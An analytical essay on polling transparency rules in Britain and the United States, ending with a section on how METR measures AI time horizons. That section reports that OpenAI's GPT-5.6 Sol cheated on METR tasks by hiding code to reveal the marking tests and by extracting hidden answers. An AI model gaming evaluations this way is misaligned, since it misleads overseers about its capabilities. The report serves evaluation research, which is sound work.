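Members have two working days after publication to post the details, or can supply them on request. This lets a newspaper run a story before outsiders can check how the pollster produced the number. It also means the record may not last. Sturgis and his colleagues found that some tables from polls taken between 2010 and 2015 had already disappeared from their original web addresses.

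The remaining recommendations on the British Polling Council's rules, 11 and 12, were to require a separate margin of error for each party and a significance test for each change in its support. Since April 2018 members have instead had to attach the Council's standard statement of error to their polls. The Council derived the statement's 4-point range from the final polls at every general election since 2001. Members considered estimating each poll's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its respondents, but reasonably objected that this would ignore bias, which had caused the polling errors in 2015. The drawback is that every poll now carries the same warning, however heavily the pollster has adjusted the data.

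The statement may also overstate how accurate polls are for the largest parties, because it pools them with smaller parties whose support is easier to estimate to within 4 points. In 2015, the final polls of three of the nine members missed the Conservative share by more than 4 points.

When the Council introduced the statement, it announced that it had "responded to" all the inquiry's recommendations to it, but it had not adopted them all. The clearest gap is pre-registration. Without it, a reader can learn how a firm adjusted the polls it published, but not whether the firm tried other adjustments first or dropped a poll that looked odd.

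Before the 2015 election, the Council already required members to post a description of how they conducted and weighted their polls. The 2016 rules made that duty more specific, so any effect on accuracy would come from somewhat better disclosure, not from introducing disclosure for the first time.

### Complaints and compliance

A reader who thinks a firm has withheld something must first ask the firm, then write to the secretary of the British Polling Council. The Council's officers decide whether the firm should release more. If the firm disagrees, the case goes to a sub-committee, whose decision is final. The Council's *Making A Complaint* names no fine, suspension or other penalty. It also explains that the Council does not judge methods, so a member that discloses a terrible sampling procedure in full has met its obligations.

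Complaints have been rare. The British Polling Council's *Minutes of the Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) and the minutes of the seven previous years, which are on the same page, describe only two complaints about disclosure in any detail. One came after a minister quoted a single finding from a survey for a government department. The Council wrote to the department, which then released the related questions. The other was about a member that missed the deadline for posting its data. The Council's officers upheld the complaint but took no further action, because the data had appeared before the complainant wrote in.

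In an earlier case, Dominic Cummings, of the campaign group Vote Leave, complained about a YouGov survey of members of the CBI, a business association. The officers rejected his point about weighting but found that YouGov had not posted an adequate account of how it chose its sample. YouGov then added one, disclosing that it had invited every CBI member on a list and received 415 replies. The British Polling Council does not normally publish its findings on complaints, and did so here only because the case had attracted press interest.

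This record is consistent with good compliance. John Curtice, then the Council's president, told the 2022 meeting that members were mostly excellent at posting the required information on time. But few complaints could also mean that few people check what members post. The minutes describe no routine audit, and the Council spent only about £4,300 in the year before its 2024 meeting. Late tables are easy to notice, but probably only another pollster would notice a missing source for a weighting target.

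The rules can also leave readers uninformed when a firm follows them fully. In January 2024, a YouGov poll in the Daily Telegraph led to a dispute over who had commissioned it. The British Polling Council's *YouGov MRP poll for Conservative Britain Alliance* named the client as the Conservative Britain Alliance and stated that YouGov had broken no rules. Firms must name their client, but not who funds the client. Members had decided in 2019 that a duty to reveal much more about funding would breach confidentiality.

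By 2025 the officers thought that the rules had not kept up with events and were imprecise in places. The rules gave especially little detail about the large modelled polls that estimate a result for each constituency, which had prompted most of the enquiries to the president during the 2024 campaign. Members agreed to form a working party on these polls and to consider a wider redraft of the rules.

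### What the pollsters changed before 2017

The British Polling Council had planned to publish an account of its members' new methods in 2019, ahead of an election expected in 2020. Theresa May called an early election for June 2017, so the Council published *How Have The Polls Changed Since 2015?* during that campaign. The paper summarised each firm's main changes since the last general election, while the rule on method changes covered only those since the firm's last poll.

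No two firms had made the same changes, and some had made opposite ones. Ipsos MORI had begun to weight by newspaper readership because it had been interviewing too many politically engaged people. YouGov had stopped weighting by readership because too few people still read printed papers. Opinium now gave half weight to people who supported a party but disapproved of its leader.

Pollsters most often changed how they adjusted for turnout, even though the inquiry had found that turnout weights contributed almost nothing to the error. ComRes disagreed and concluded that the critical factor was turnout, not sampling. It had built a model that predicted turnout from age and social class. When it applied the model to its final poll of 2015, the Conservative lead rose from 1 point to 5, closer to the actual 6.6.

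Both findings can be true. A turnout model based on age and class gives less weight to young and working-class respondents. If a sample has too many Labour supporters in those groups, the lower weight will bring the estimated lead closer to the truth, whether or not those people vote.

An invented example shows how much turnout assumptions can change a poll's result. Suppose that people under 35 are 30% of adults and favour Labour by 35 points, while older people favour the Conservatives by 16. If 85% of the younger group and 90% of the older group say they will vote, and the pollster believes them, the Conservatives lead by 1.3 points. If the pollster instead assumes turnout of 45% and 75%, based on the last election, the lead grows to 5.6 points. If younger turnout is actually 60% and older turnout is 75%, the true lead is 3.0 points, so the model overstates it by 2.6 points.

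ICM had changed more than any other firm. It had moved from telephone to online interviews and doubled its usual sample to 2,000. It matched turnout in each age and class group to the level reported for 2015 and weighted by interest in politics. It now based its past-vote target on the last election result alone, instead of mixing that result with how people in its recent polls recalled voting. Undecided people who had voted Conservative or Labour last time now counted as three-quarters of a vote for that party, up from half. ICM also assumed that people who gave neither a current nor a past preference were 20% more likely to vote Conservative and 20% less likely to vote Labour.

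Survation kept its 2015 methods for online polls, and for telephone polls it kept the methods of the unpublished poll that had almost exactly matched the election result.

The Conservatives won the 2017 vote in Great Britain by about 2.5 points, with 43% to Labour's 41%. The table compares this result with five firms' final polls.

| Firm | Main approach to turnout | Final Conservative lead | Error on the lead |
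|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | Matched to 2015 turnout by age and class | 12 | 9.5 too high |
| ComRes | Predicted from age and class | 10 | 7.5 too high |
| YouGov | Stated likelihood, halved for people who did not vote in 2015 | 7 | 4.5 too high |
| Kantar | Predicted from stated likelihood, age and past voting | 5 | 2.5 too high |
| Survation | No change from 2015 | 1 | 1.5 too low |

The firm that changed nothing came closest. ICM and ComRes, which relied most on age and class, did worst, with both putting Labour on 34%, 7 points too low. The invented example would lead us to expect this if more young people voted than the models assumed, or if the samples were less tilted to Labour than in 2015.

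The evidence against the turnout models is only suggestive. Kantar also used age and did fairly well. ICM had changed so much at once that no one can tell from its final figure which change caused the error. YouGov had tried to act on the inquiry's diagnosis by recruiting people with little interest in politics, but still overstated the lead. Survation may have been lucky, though two accurate results from one telephone method make luck a less convincing explanation than it was in 2016.

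ComRes and Ipsos MORI had both reported that their new methods would have improved their 2015 polls. This was weak support, since they had designed those methods after seeing what went wrong in 2015. A correction that fits one election may produce the opposite error at the next, or fail several elections later. After 1992, pollsters introduced past-vote weighting and reallocated undecided people to stop understating the Conservatives. According to Sturgis and colleagues, this seemed to work for four elections before the old error returned.

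### Errors since the rule change

The first votes under the new rules came within three months, and the polls were much more accurate for one than for the other. In May 2016, three of the four final polls for the London mayoral election had the deciding round exactly right at 57% to 43%, and the fourth was one point out. In June, all seven members' final polls on membership of the European Union overstated support for remaining, by an average of 4.3 points. Accuracy in general elections has been just as uneven. The figures for the polls after 2015 are approximate averages.

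| Election | Lead in the final polls | Actual lead in Great Britain | Error on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | None | Conservatives by 6.6 | 6.6 points in Labour's favour |
| 2017 | Conservatives by 8 | Conservatives by 2.5 | About 5.5 in the Conservatives' favour |
| 2019 | Conservatives by 9.5 | Conservatives by 11.7 | About 2 in Labour's favour |
| 2024 | Labour by 17 | Labour by 10 | About 7 in Labour's favour |

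The polls were much better in 2019, but the error in 2024 was about as large as the 2015 error that had led to the inquiry. It caused far less fuss because Labour won easily. Sturgis and colleagues noticed the same pattern in 1997, when the average error on the two main parties' shares was 3.1 points, against 3.3 in 2015. Nobody held an inquiry in 1997 because the polls had correctly pointed to a Labour landslide.

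The usual explanations for 2024 are that some Labour supporters switched late, that others stayed at home because the result looked certain, and that the samples again had too many Labour voters. The re-contact surveys of 2015 show how to test these explanations. If the same respondents report a different vote after the election, the cause is late switching. If they report not voting, and the official registers confirm it, the cause is turnout. If neither accounts for the gap, there is reason to suspect the sample. At the Council's meeting in January 2025, nearly seven months after the vote, its president Jane Green was concerned that members had still posted relatively little analysis of what had happened. Members agreed that they did not need to present a single answer.

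Three elections cannot show whether the 2016 rules made polls more accurate. The firms tend to be wrong together, so ten polls at one election give little more evidence than one. Between 1945 and 2015, the average error on the two main parties' shares ranged from 0.8 to 4.6 points and averaged 2.2 overall. If a quarter of that range is a fair estimate of the normal variation between elections, the average of three elections is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. The rules would have had to halve the typical error for anyone to distinguish their effect from chance.

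Even a large improvement in accuracy would be hard to attribute to disclosure. The rules applied to all the Council's members at once, so there was no similar group of British firms to compare them with. In the same period, pollsters moved online, began to weight by education and referendum vote, and faced an electorate whose loyalties were changing unusually fast. The inquiry also published its advice on sampling and disclosure on the same day, so either could have caused a fall in errors.

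The declarations were more useful for diagnosing errors. During the 2017 campaign, anyone could see that the firms disagreed about turnout and ask whether young people would vote as they had in 2015. Afterwards, analysts could compare each firm's error with its list of changes. The comparison made turnout models an obvious possible cause and cast doubt on the idea that every firm had repeated the mistake of 2015. The inquiry into the 2015 polls had also used the record of mid-campaign changes to conclude that they had not caused most of the convergence between polls.

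But a list of changes only narrows down the possible causes of an error, without showing how much each contributed. To find out how much ICM's turnout rule added to its error, an analyst would need to recalculate the final poll without it. That requires the microdata, which members must supply only to the Council's own inquiries or committees. The Council decided against a full inquiry after the 2016 referendum, saying the lessons might not apply to general elections.

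The 2017 declarations were also provisional. Kantar was still planning to change how it treated undecided people in its final polls, and Panelbase was considering a new turnout estimate. Both disclosed this, but without pre-registration neither had to commit to a method before seeing its own results and other pollsters'.

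## The American Transparency Initiative and the accuracy of its members

Disclosure is voluntary for American pollsters, which allows a comparison that the British rules did not. AAPOR, their professional body, opened its Transparency Initiative to every survey organisation in October 2014, but only some joined. Pollsters that take part have been more accurate than those that don't, but they were already more accurate in 2000, fourteen years before the initiative opened.

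### What members have to publish

To join, a pollster sends AAPOR two of its survey reports and signs an agreement that the staff who release its polls know the disclosure rules. Two reviewers check the reports, which takes about a month, and a pollster that has left something out can revise them and resubmit. AAPOR asks members once a year whether they want to stay and rechecks recent reports every two years. It has charged no fee since 2017. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative*, the reviewers do not judge the quality of a member's methods. The British Polling Council takes the same position. AAPOR keeps applications confidential, so outsiders cannot find out how often its reviewers find omissions.

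Members must publish the main facts about a survey when they release the results, and supply other facts within 30 days of a request. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Disclosure Elements* (2021) covered weighting in a single sentence, which required members to disclose the variables and the sources of the targets. AAPOR's *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026) requires the same for every step of the weighting, from correcting for people's different chances of selection to matching population totals. A pollster that did not weight its data must say so.

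AAPOR's duty to name sources goes further than the British overview, but AAPOR does not require members to declare a change of method since the last poll, as the British rules do. Its requirements also cover only new data, so a member that publishes a chart of ten years of polls has to describe only how it produced the latest one. Members do not have to publish the target figures either. In Josh Clinton's exercise, naming Gallup as the source of the party target would have been enough, even without the month a reader would need to look up the figure.

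The 2021 list did not mention AI. Members must now disclose any use of it to collect or process data, including the task it performed and the points at which researchers checked its output. If AI generated some of the answers in place of people, the pollster must explain how, make clear that not all the participants were human, and give the number of human responses from each source. The weak point is that a member who doesn't know what the AI did, or whether anyone checked it, can just say so. AI-generated answers were probably rare in election polls in 2024. No firm that answered a questionnaire from Pasek and colleagues, the AAPOR task force on that year's polls, reported using them, though one was not sure.

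### How much pollsters disclosed in 2014

Shortly before the Initiative opened, HuffPost measured what pollsters were already publishing about their methods. In June 2014 its analysts took the latest one or two state or district polls from each of 86 pollsters, 140 polls in all. They searched press releases and easily found pages of the pollsters' websites, and counted a method as disclosed even if it was only mentioned.

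| What the pollster mentioned | Share of the 140 polls |
|---|---|
| Weighting, or stratifying (controlling the make-up of the sample during interviewing) | 43% |
| How it selected people for the sample | 33% |
| The list it selected them from | 24% |
| All three | 16% |
| At least one of the three | 48% |
| The response rate | 3 polls |

Virtually all pollsters have to weight or stratify, so in most of the 57% of polls with no mention of either, the pollster had probably adjusted the figures without disclosing it. Pollsters disclosed the make-up of their samples more often, and 62% of the polls included a breakdown by party.

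Pasek and colleagues saw real progress after 2016, though gaps remained. Measuring how much the Initiative contributed would require a second count under the same rules, preferably one that separates members from non-members. Such a count might still find few response rates, because the 2014 scheme required members to disclose them only on request.

### What 538's accuracy figures compare

In January 2024, the data-journalism site 538, formerly FiveThirtyEight, published new ratings of 540 American polling organisations, according to Morris's *A revised method for measuring pollster quality, now published at 538*. The ratings measured accuracy by averaging a pollster's error and its bias, after adjusting for how hard each contest was to poll. Error and bias can differ a lot. For example, a pollster that overstates the Democratic lead by 4 points in one poll and 8 in the next, then understates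 it by 6 in a third, has an average error of 6 points but a bias of only 2.

*What are the best pollsters in America?* (538, 2024) counts pollsters as participants if they belonged to the Transparency Initiative in December 2023 or shared their data with the Roper Center, a polling archive at Cornell University. In 2000, participants scored about 2.3 points better than the average pollster and over 3.5 points better than non-participants. 538 writes that "that difference" had shrunk to about 1.8 points in 2022, but doesn't make clear which difference it means. The lead over non-participants may have roughly halved, or the lead over the average pollster may have fallen by about a fifth.

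The gap in 2000 suggests that the firms that would later choose openness were already better at polling. It can't be an effect of joining, since 538 sorted the pollsters by what they were doing 23 years later. The gap may exaggerate how much better those firms were, because a firm that polled badly in 2000 and closed in 2005 never had the chance to join the Initiative, so it presumably counts as a non-participant and lowers that group's score. Few of the firms that polled in 2022 would have closed by December 2023, which makes the later comparison fairer. The gap could therefore have shrunk without any pollster getting better or worse, so the fall doesn't show that the Initiative had no effect.

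538 also scored pollsters directly on what they disclosed. Its researchers gave every poll in its archive since 2016 one point for each of ten items it disclosed, such as the exact question wording and the sample sizes of important subgroups. A pollster's score combined the weighted average for its polls with whether it belonged to the Initiative or shared data with Roper. Only the Marquette Law School Poll received a perfect 10, according to Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll rated nation's third best poll, also most transparent* (2024).

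538 cited research by Mark Blumenthal, a pollster who had helped develop this score, to justify using it as a guide to future accuracy. The article first said he had found that pollsters who release more information tend to be more accurate in the long run. 538 corrected this the day the article was published, because his finding covered only the 2022 election cycle.

One election cycle is weak evidence, especially as the effects of openness and partisanship were hard to separate in 2022. The Bulwark's *The (Nonpartisan) Polls Were Fine, Actually* reported that Republican firms such as the Trafalgar Group had overstated their party's strength by roughly 3 points more than non-partisan polls, and that Trafalgar did not meet industry transparency standards. In 2024 most polls overstated Democratic support, and Pasek and colleagues found Republican-affiliated firms slightly more accurate than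 the rest. A secretive firm whose polls always leaned Republican would therefore have seemed inaccurate in 2022 and accurate in 2024 without changing its methods.

The rankings can't show whether openness goes with accuracy either, because they partly reward openness. 538 combined accuracy and transparency into a single star rating, and Silver Bulletin, where 538's founder Nate Silver now publishes his ratings, gives a bonus to pollsters that join the Initiative or share data with Roper. Marquette University's *Marquette Law School Poll again ranked No. 2 in annual national pollster* (2026) reported that Marquette came second of more than 500 pollsters in Silver Bulletin's ratings in January 2026. Marquette may well deserve the place, but its rank is partly a reward for openness.

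### Murray's objection to the transparency bonus

Silver first gave open pollsters a bonus in June 2010, when the Initiative was only a plan. The bonus went to firms that belonged to the National Council on Public Polls, an industry group, or had endorsed the plan by 1 June. Patrick Murray of the Monmouth University Polling Institute objected in *Are Nate Silver's Pollster Ratings "Done Right"* (2010), pointing out that the early endorsers had either helped with the planning or happened to attend AAPOR's conference in May. AAPOR did not issue its general call for support until 7 June, the day after Silver published the ratings.

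Murray also thought the statistical case was weak. Silver had tried to predict pollsters' scores from whether they counted as transparent, whether they were partisan and whether they polled over the internet. Together these explained 3% of the variance. Transparency narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only partisanship met it.

The 3% is less damning than it sounds, because 157 of the 262 pollsters had fewer than five polls. Much of the variation in scores was therefore luck, and no fact about the firms could have explained a large part of it. Murray had a better argument, based on how many polls each firm had published. About 70% of the transparent pollsters had at least ten, compared with 19% of the others. Firms with few polls tend to have larger errors, so the bonus may have been rewarding experience rather than transparency. The table gives his average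 scores, where lower is better.

| Pollsters | Transparent | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 262 | −0.63 (27 firms) | +0.68 (235 firms) | 1.31 |
| Ten or more polls | −0.32 (19 firms) | +0.03 (44 firms) | 0.35 |
| Fewer than ten polls | −1.38 (8 firms) | +0.83 (191 firms) | 2.21 |

If the other firms are weighted so that 70% of them have ten or more polls, their average score falls from +0.68 to +0.27, and the gap falls from 1.31 to 0.90. The difference in output therefore accounts for about a third of the gap. Nearly three-quarters of the rest comes from the eight small transparent firms, and so few firms are a weak basis for a bonus.

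None of Murray's own tests found a significant difference between the two groups. But those tests assume that scores vary equally in both groups, and the transparent firms' scores varied much less. Based on the standard errors he reported, the gap for all pollsters is about 3.6 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. For pollsters with ten or more polls, it is only about 1.2 times. Murray was probably right about established pollsters but too dismissive of the overall gap.

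The bonus had a large effect on the published ranking. In HuffPost's *Rating Pollster Accuracy*, Blumenthal tried to replicate Silver's scores after removing the bonus and a penalty for internet polls, and the number of transparent pollsters in the top 30 fell from 23 to 7. All seven were in the top 13, though, so some of the most open firms were also among the most accurate even without the bonus.

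### Whether joining improves a pollster

Open pollsters could be more accurate because better firms choose to join the initiative (selection) or because joining makes firms better (effect). The 2010 list is clear evidence of selection. Blumenthal said that nobody, including Silver, believed a promise made a few weeks earlier had made pollsters more accurate over the previous ten years. 538's figures for 2000 are also evidence of selection.

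Selection can arise because a firm with a careful method loses little by describing it and may gain clients who recognise good work, while a firm that guesses its targets, or tunes them until the result looks right, has good reason to stay out. Joining also takes staff time, which a university or a large news organisation can spare more easily than a two-person company.

To measure the effect of joining on accuracy, a researcher would need to know when each firm joined. Suppose the joiners' average error fell from 4 points to 3 after they joined. If the average error of firms that had not joined fell from 5 to 4 over the same elections, joining probably made no difference, even though the joiners were a point more accurate throughout. Firms have been joining since 2014, so this comparison may be possible, but 538 did not report one. Pasek and colleagues compared firms by political alignment,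 experience and number of polls, but not by membership.

Even if joining does not make a pollster more accurate, membership can still be useful to readers if more accurate pollsters are more likely to join. Silver found that a pollster's past accuracy is more noise than signal until it has about 30 polls, HuffPost reported in 2014, and he recommended relying on methodological standards until then. This is sensible advice for someone choosing between two unfamiliar polls. But forcing the remaining firms to disclose would not necessarily make them as accurate as the volunteers, and membership would become a poorer guide once everyone had to join.

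### The missing education weights of 2016

AAPOR's reviews of past elections show what outsiders can learn from pollsters' accounts of their weighting. The 2016 review attributed part of the overstatement of Hillary Clinton's support to the failure of many state polls to weight by education. Readers can detect this fault from a list of adjustment variables, because education is not on it. The omission had done little harm before, probably because education had been less closely tied to how people voted, according to Keeter (2018), in *Ask the Expert*.

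Pollsters could then try weighting by education on their own data, and Keeter asked more than a dozen of them what they had done. The University of New Hampshire had badly understated Republican support in 2016. When it reweighted its polls by education, they matched the outcome of every race, and it has used the weight ever since. Rutgers University and Goucher College also adopted it.

Other pollsters refused to weight by education. Christopher Newport University in Virginia found that doing so would have made its accurate final poll of 2016 inaccurate. It would also have turned a 6-point Democratic lead into a tie in the university's last poll of the 2017 governor's race, which the Democrat won by about 9 points. Marist University already weighted by income, which is related to education, and found no improvement when it experimented with education weights. Its polling director, Lee Miringoff,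 objected that AAPOR had based its advice on fitting old polls to a known result. His objection was reasonable, since the British turnout models of 2017 had been fitted the same way and failed.

Marquette's polling fits the diagnosis least well. Marquette, which 538 rated the most transparent pollster, had always weighted by education, yet in 2016 it put Clinton 6 points ahead in Wisconsin, and Donald Trump won the state by 1.

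The remedy seemed to work at first. Polls for the 2018 midterm elections overstated the Democrats by an average of only 0.1 points, but the 2020 polls cast doubt on that success. The table gives Pasek and colleagues' figures for the last two weeks of each presidential campaign, with errors measured in points on the lead.

| Polls | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contests: average error | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
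| All contests: Democratic lead overstated by | 3.1 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| National presidential: average error | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| National presidential: Democratic lead overstated by | 1.0 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| State presidential: average error | 5.7 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| State presidential: Democratic lead overstated by | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Education weighting did not eliminate the error. The average error of state presidential polls fell by 0.9 points in 2020, and the new weights may have helped, but those polls overstated Democratic support by more than in 2016. National polls got worse on both measures. AAPOR's review of 2020 found that the error was largest in estimates of Republican support and that pollsters' design decisions could not fully explain it. As in Britain in 2015, the problem may have been who responded, with too few Republicans answering within each weighted group. A list of weighting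 variables would not reveal this.

An ABC News and Washington Post poll of Wisconsin in October 2020 put Joe Biden 17 points ahead, but he won the state by less than 1. The Post had weighted by education for years. It also told readers, in the eighth paragraph of its report, that the sample contained slightly more people who had voted for Clinton than for Trump in 2016. According to The Washington Times (2022), weighting the poll to match the 2016 electorate would have cut Biden's lead to 12 points. A careful reader could have discounted the reported lead, but correcting the disclosed fault would have removed less than a third of the error. ABC and the Post later shared the raw data from their 2020 polls and invited outsiders to analyse them.

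### Methods and errors in 2024

In 2024 the average error fell to 3.3 points, and state presidential polls were more accurate than in any election since 1944. National polls were only as accurate as their long-run average. The polls overstated support for the Democrats for the third presidential election in a row.

Pasek and colleagues looked for the methods behind the better results and found little. Accuracy did not differ consistently between telephone and online polls. Polls that drew their samples from official voter lists did slightly worse in some comparisons, and the task force could not explain why. Polls weighted by the party respondents said they identified with were sometimes slightly more accurate, while those weighted by the party on respondents' voter registration were sometimes slightly less accurate. Firms that gave each respondent a probability of voting did better than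 those that sorted people into voters and non-voters. However, the evidence on turnout models came only from firms that had answered the questionnaire, and firms that used one of these methods often used several others.

This weakens the idea that readers can pick out the accurate polls from a list of methods, but it does not show that methods are unimportant. Most firms weighted by much the same demographic variables in 2024, so the task force had few polls without them for comparison. It could also see that a firm had weighted by party, but often not which targets the firm had used. In Josh Clinton's survey, switching from one party target to another moved the lead by 3 points, more than the average error of that year's national polls. A comparison that puts both versions in the same category would not detect that difference.

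The task force had trouble establishing how pollsters had conducted their polls. Members read the releases for the final two weeks' polls and coded the methods by hand. For many other polls, they used ChatGPT to summarise the published documents and then searched the summaries for terms such as "live interviewer". They also asked 86 of the most active pollsters to complete a questionnaire and share data. Thirty-nine completed it, and 24 shared data from at least one poll. Because these firms volunteered, they were probably more open than average. If less open firms make different mistakes, the task force's most detailed analysis would have missed them.

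Still, the shared data showed problems that method statements could not have revealed. In the most Republican counties, the people who answered polls were more Democratic than their neighbours. The polls also overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters and underestimated how many people who had not voted in 2020 would vote in 2024. On average across all contests, the polls got the Democratic share almost exactly right but put the Republican share 2.7 points too low. The task force promised to publish its code and its database of polls, but only its members have access to the individual records, so outsiders can't check these findings against the raw answers.

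The public record is also easily lost. Much of the information on methods came from 538, which ABC has since closed, and the earlier archive at Pollster.com fell into disuse after 2016. Pasek and colleagues warn that pollsters can't rely on other organisations to preserve what they disclose.

### Herding

The 2024 polls agreed unusually closely. In the battleground states, the leads they reported varied around each state's average with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. In a tied race, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 3.2 points among polls of 1,000 randomly chosen voters. Some observers suspected that firms were herding towards their rivals' results.

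Weighting by past vote offers an innocent explanation for the small variation between polls, because most people vote the same way in consecutive elections. Suppose everyone in a sample voted last time and 94% will support the same party again. Weighting the sample to the last result then largely determines the estimate, and reduces the chance variation from 3.2 points to about 1.5. When Pasek and colleagues reweighted the shared data to common demographics and the 2020 result, the variation between polls fell to about the level that the firms' own weights had produced.

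The task force also tested for herding directly. A firm that copies its rivals can copy only polls that are already published, so its results should be closer to the average of other polls from the previous week than to the average from the following week. The researchers found no such pattern overall. One firm's results were significantly closer to the earlier polls, but in a test of many firms, one or two may show this pattern by chance.

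However, the test would probably miss some herding. The polls moved little that October, and when the average hardly changes from one week to the next, a copied poll will be equally close to both weeks' averages. The finding is best read as a lack of evidence for herding, with a plausible alternative explanation for the close agreement.

Herding also makes accuracy a poor guide to whether a pollster works honestly. Silver concluded in 2010 that Strategic Vision's polls were probably fake, yet the firm was among the 30 most accurate pollsters both in his ranking and in Blumenthal's version without the bonus. A pollster that does conduct polls could get a similar record by changing a weighting target until its result matched everyone else's. An Initiative member would have to name the source of the new target, but would not have to disclose that it had changed the target or why.

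## METR's time horizons and ARC-AGI-3 scores

METR and the ARC Prize Foundation are non-profits that test other organisations' AI models. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, while ARC Prize scores models on puzzle games that come without instructions. Both have reported changes of method that an American pollster would not have to disclose, and both have published several results for one model, each under a different rule.

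### How METR calculates a time horizon

A score of 60% on a set of programming tasks means little to anyone who hasn't seen the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed measuring models against human working time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled humans need to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timing them on tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that one person completes in two hours and another in eight counts as a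 four-hour task. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

Each model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^slope)

When a task is as long as the horizon, the success rate is 50% whatever the slope. The slope determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The curve gives the following success rates for a hypothetical model with a four-hour horizon.

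| Task length | Success rate with a slope of 1 | Success rate with a slope of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 33% |

METR's software finds the horizon and slope that make the model's passes and fails most probable. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty versions of one problem don't dominate the result. To calculate the confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks and attempts, and recalculates the horizon each time.

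METR measures time horizons against human completion times, which are least certain for the longest tasks. In a March review of its own modelling, METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The current suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and only five of them have a measured human time. The best models' horizons now fall in that range.

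People often misread the time horizon as the time an AI can work unattended. In a January piece for METR (2026), one of the method's main developers complained about this and added that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

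### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

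METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also published what happened to Sol's horizon under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work.

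Pollsters face a similar choice about undecided voters. In the first invented poll, leaving them out raised Party A from 41% to 46%, and assuming they would all vote for Party A would have raised it to 51%. Only a tenth of that sample was undecided, so the choice couldn't change the result by more than 10 points.

A time horizon has no upper limit. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so if a model passes most of the longest ones, its horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives a 50% success rate, is longer than any task tested. Scoring a few long tasks differently can then move the horizon by hundreds of hours. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

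Discarding Sol's cheating runs removed more evidence than the other options would have, although it looks like the neutral choice. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about Sol.

The standard rule is probably the best of the three, since METR scored earlier models the same way and Sol can be compared with them. It may still understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting the cheating runs as successes may overstate Sol's ability, although finding a hidden test suite and breaking into it also takes some skill.

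Another difference from polling is that METR has to detect cheating, while undecided voters identify themselves. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Undetected cheating counts as a success under all three rules. METR did not give Sol's rate of cheating, so readers can see how much the choice of rule matters but not how many runs it affected. METR suspects that cheating rates also depend on the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks.

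METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR explained this, readers know that its conclusion did not depend on the 11.3-hour figure and that part of the evidence came from the company under evaluation.

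Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

At least two news outlets made the uncertainty their main point, helped by the fact that METR had not offered a single headline number. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explained the scoring rules and noted that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* also gave the confidence interval for the standard figure.

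### The new task suite of January 2026

METR had changed its method twice in the months before it tested Sol. In January METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. Many of the tasks it revised or removed had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

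METR then retested models that it had already measured. The table gives some of the old and new horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's time horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes with the new tasks, without any change to the model. The shift was small relative to the uncertainty. The confidence interval had run from under 2 hours to 21 hours, and with the new tasks it ran from about 3 hours to 12 hours.

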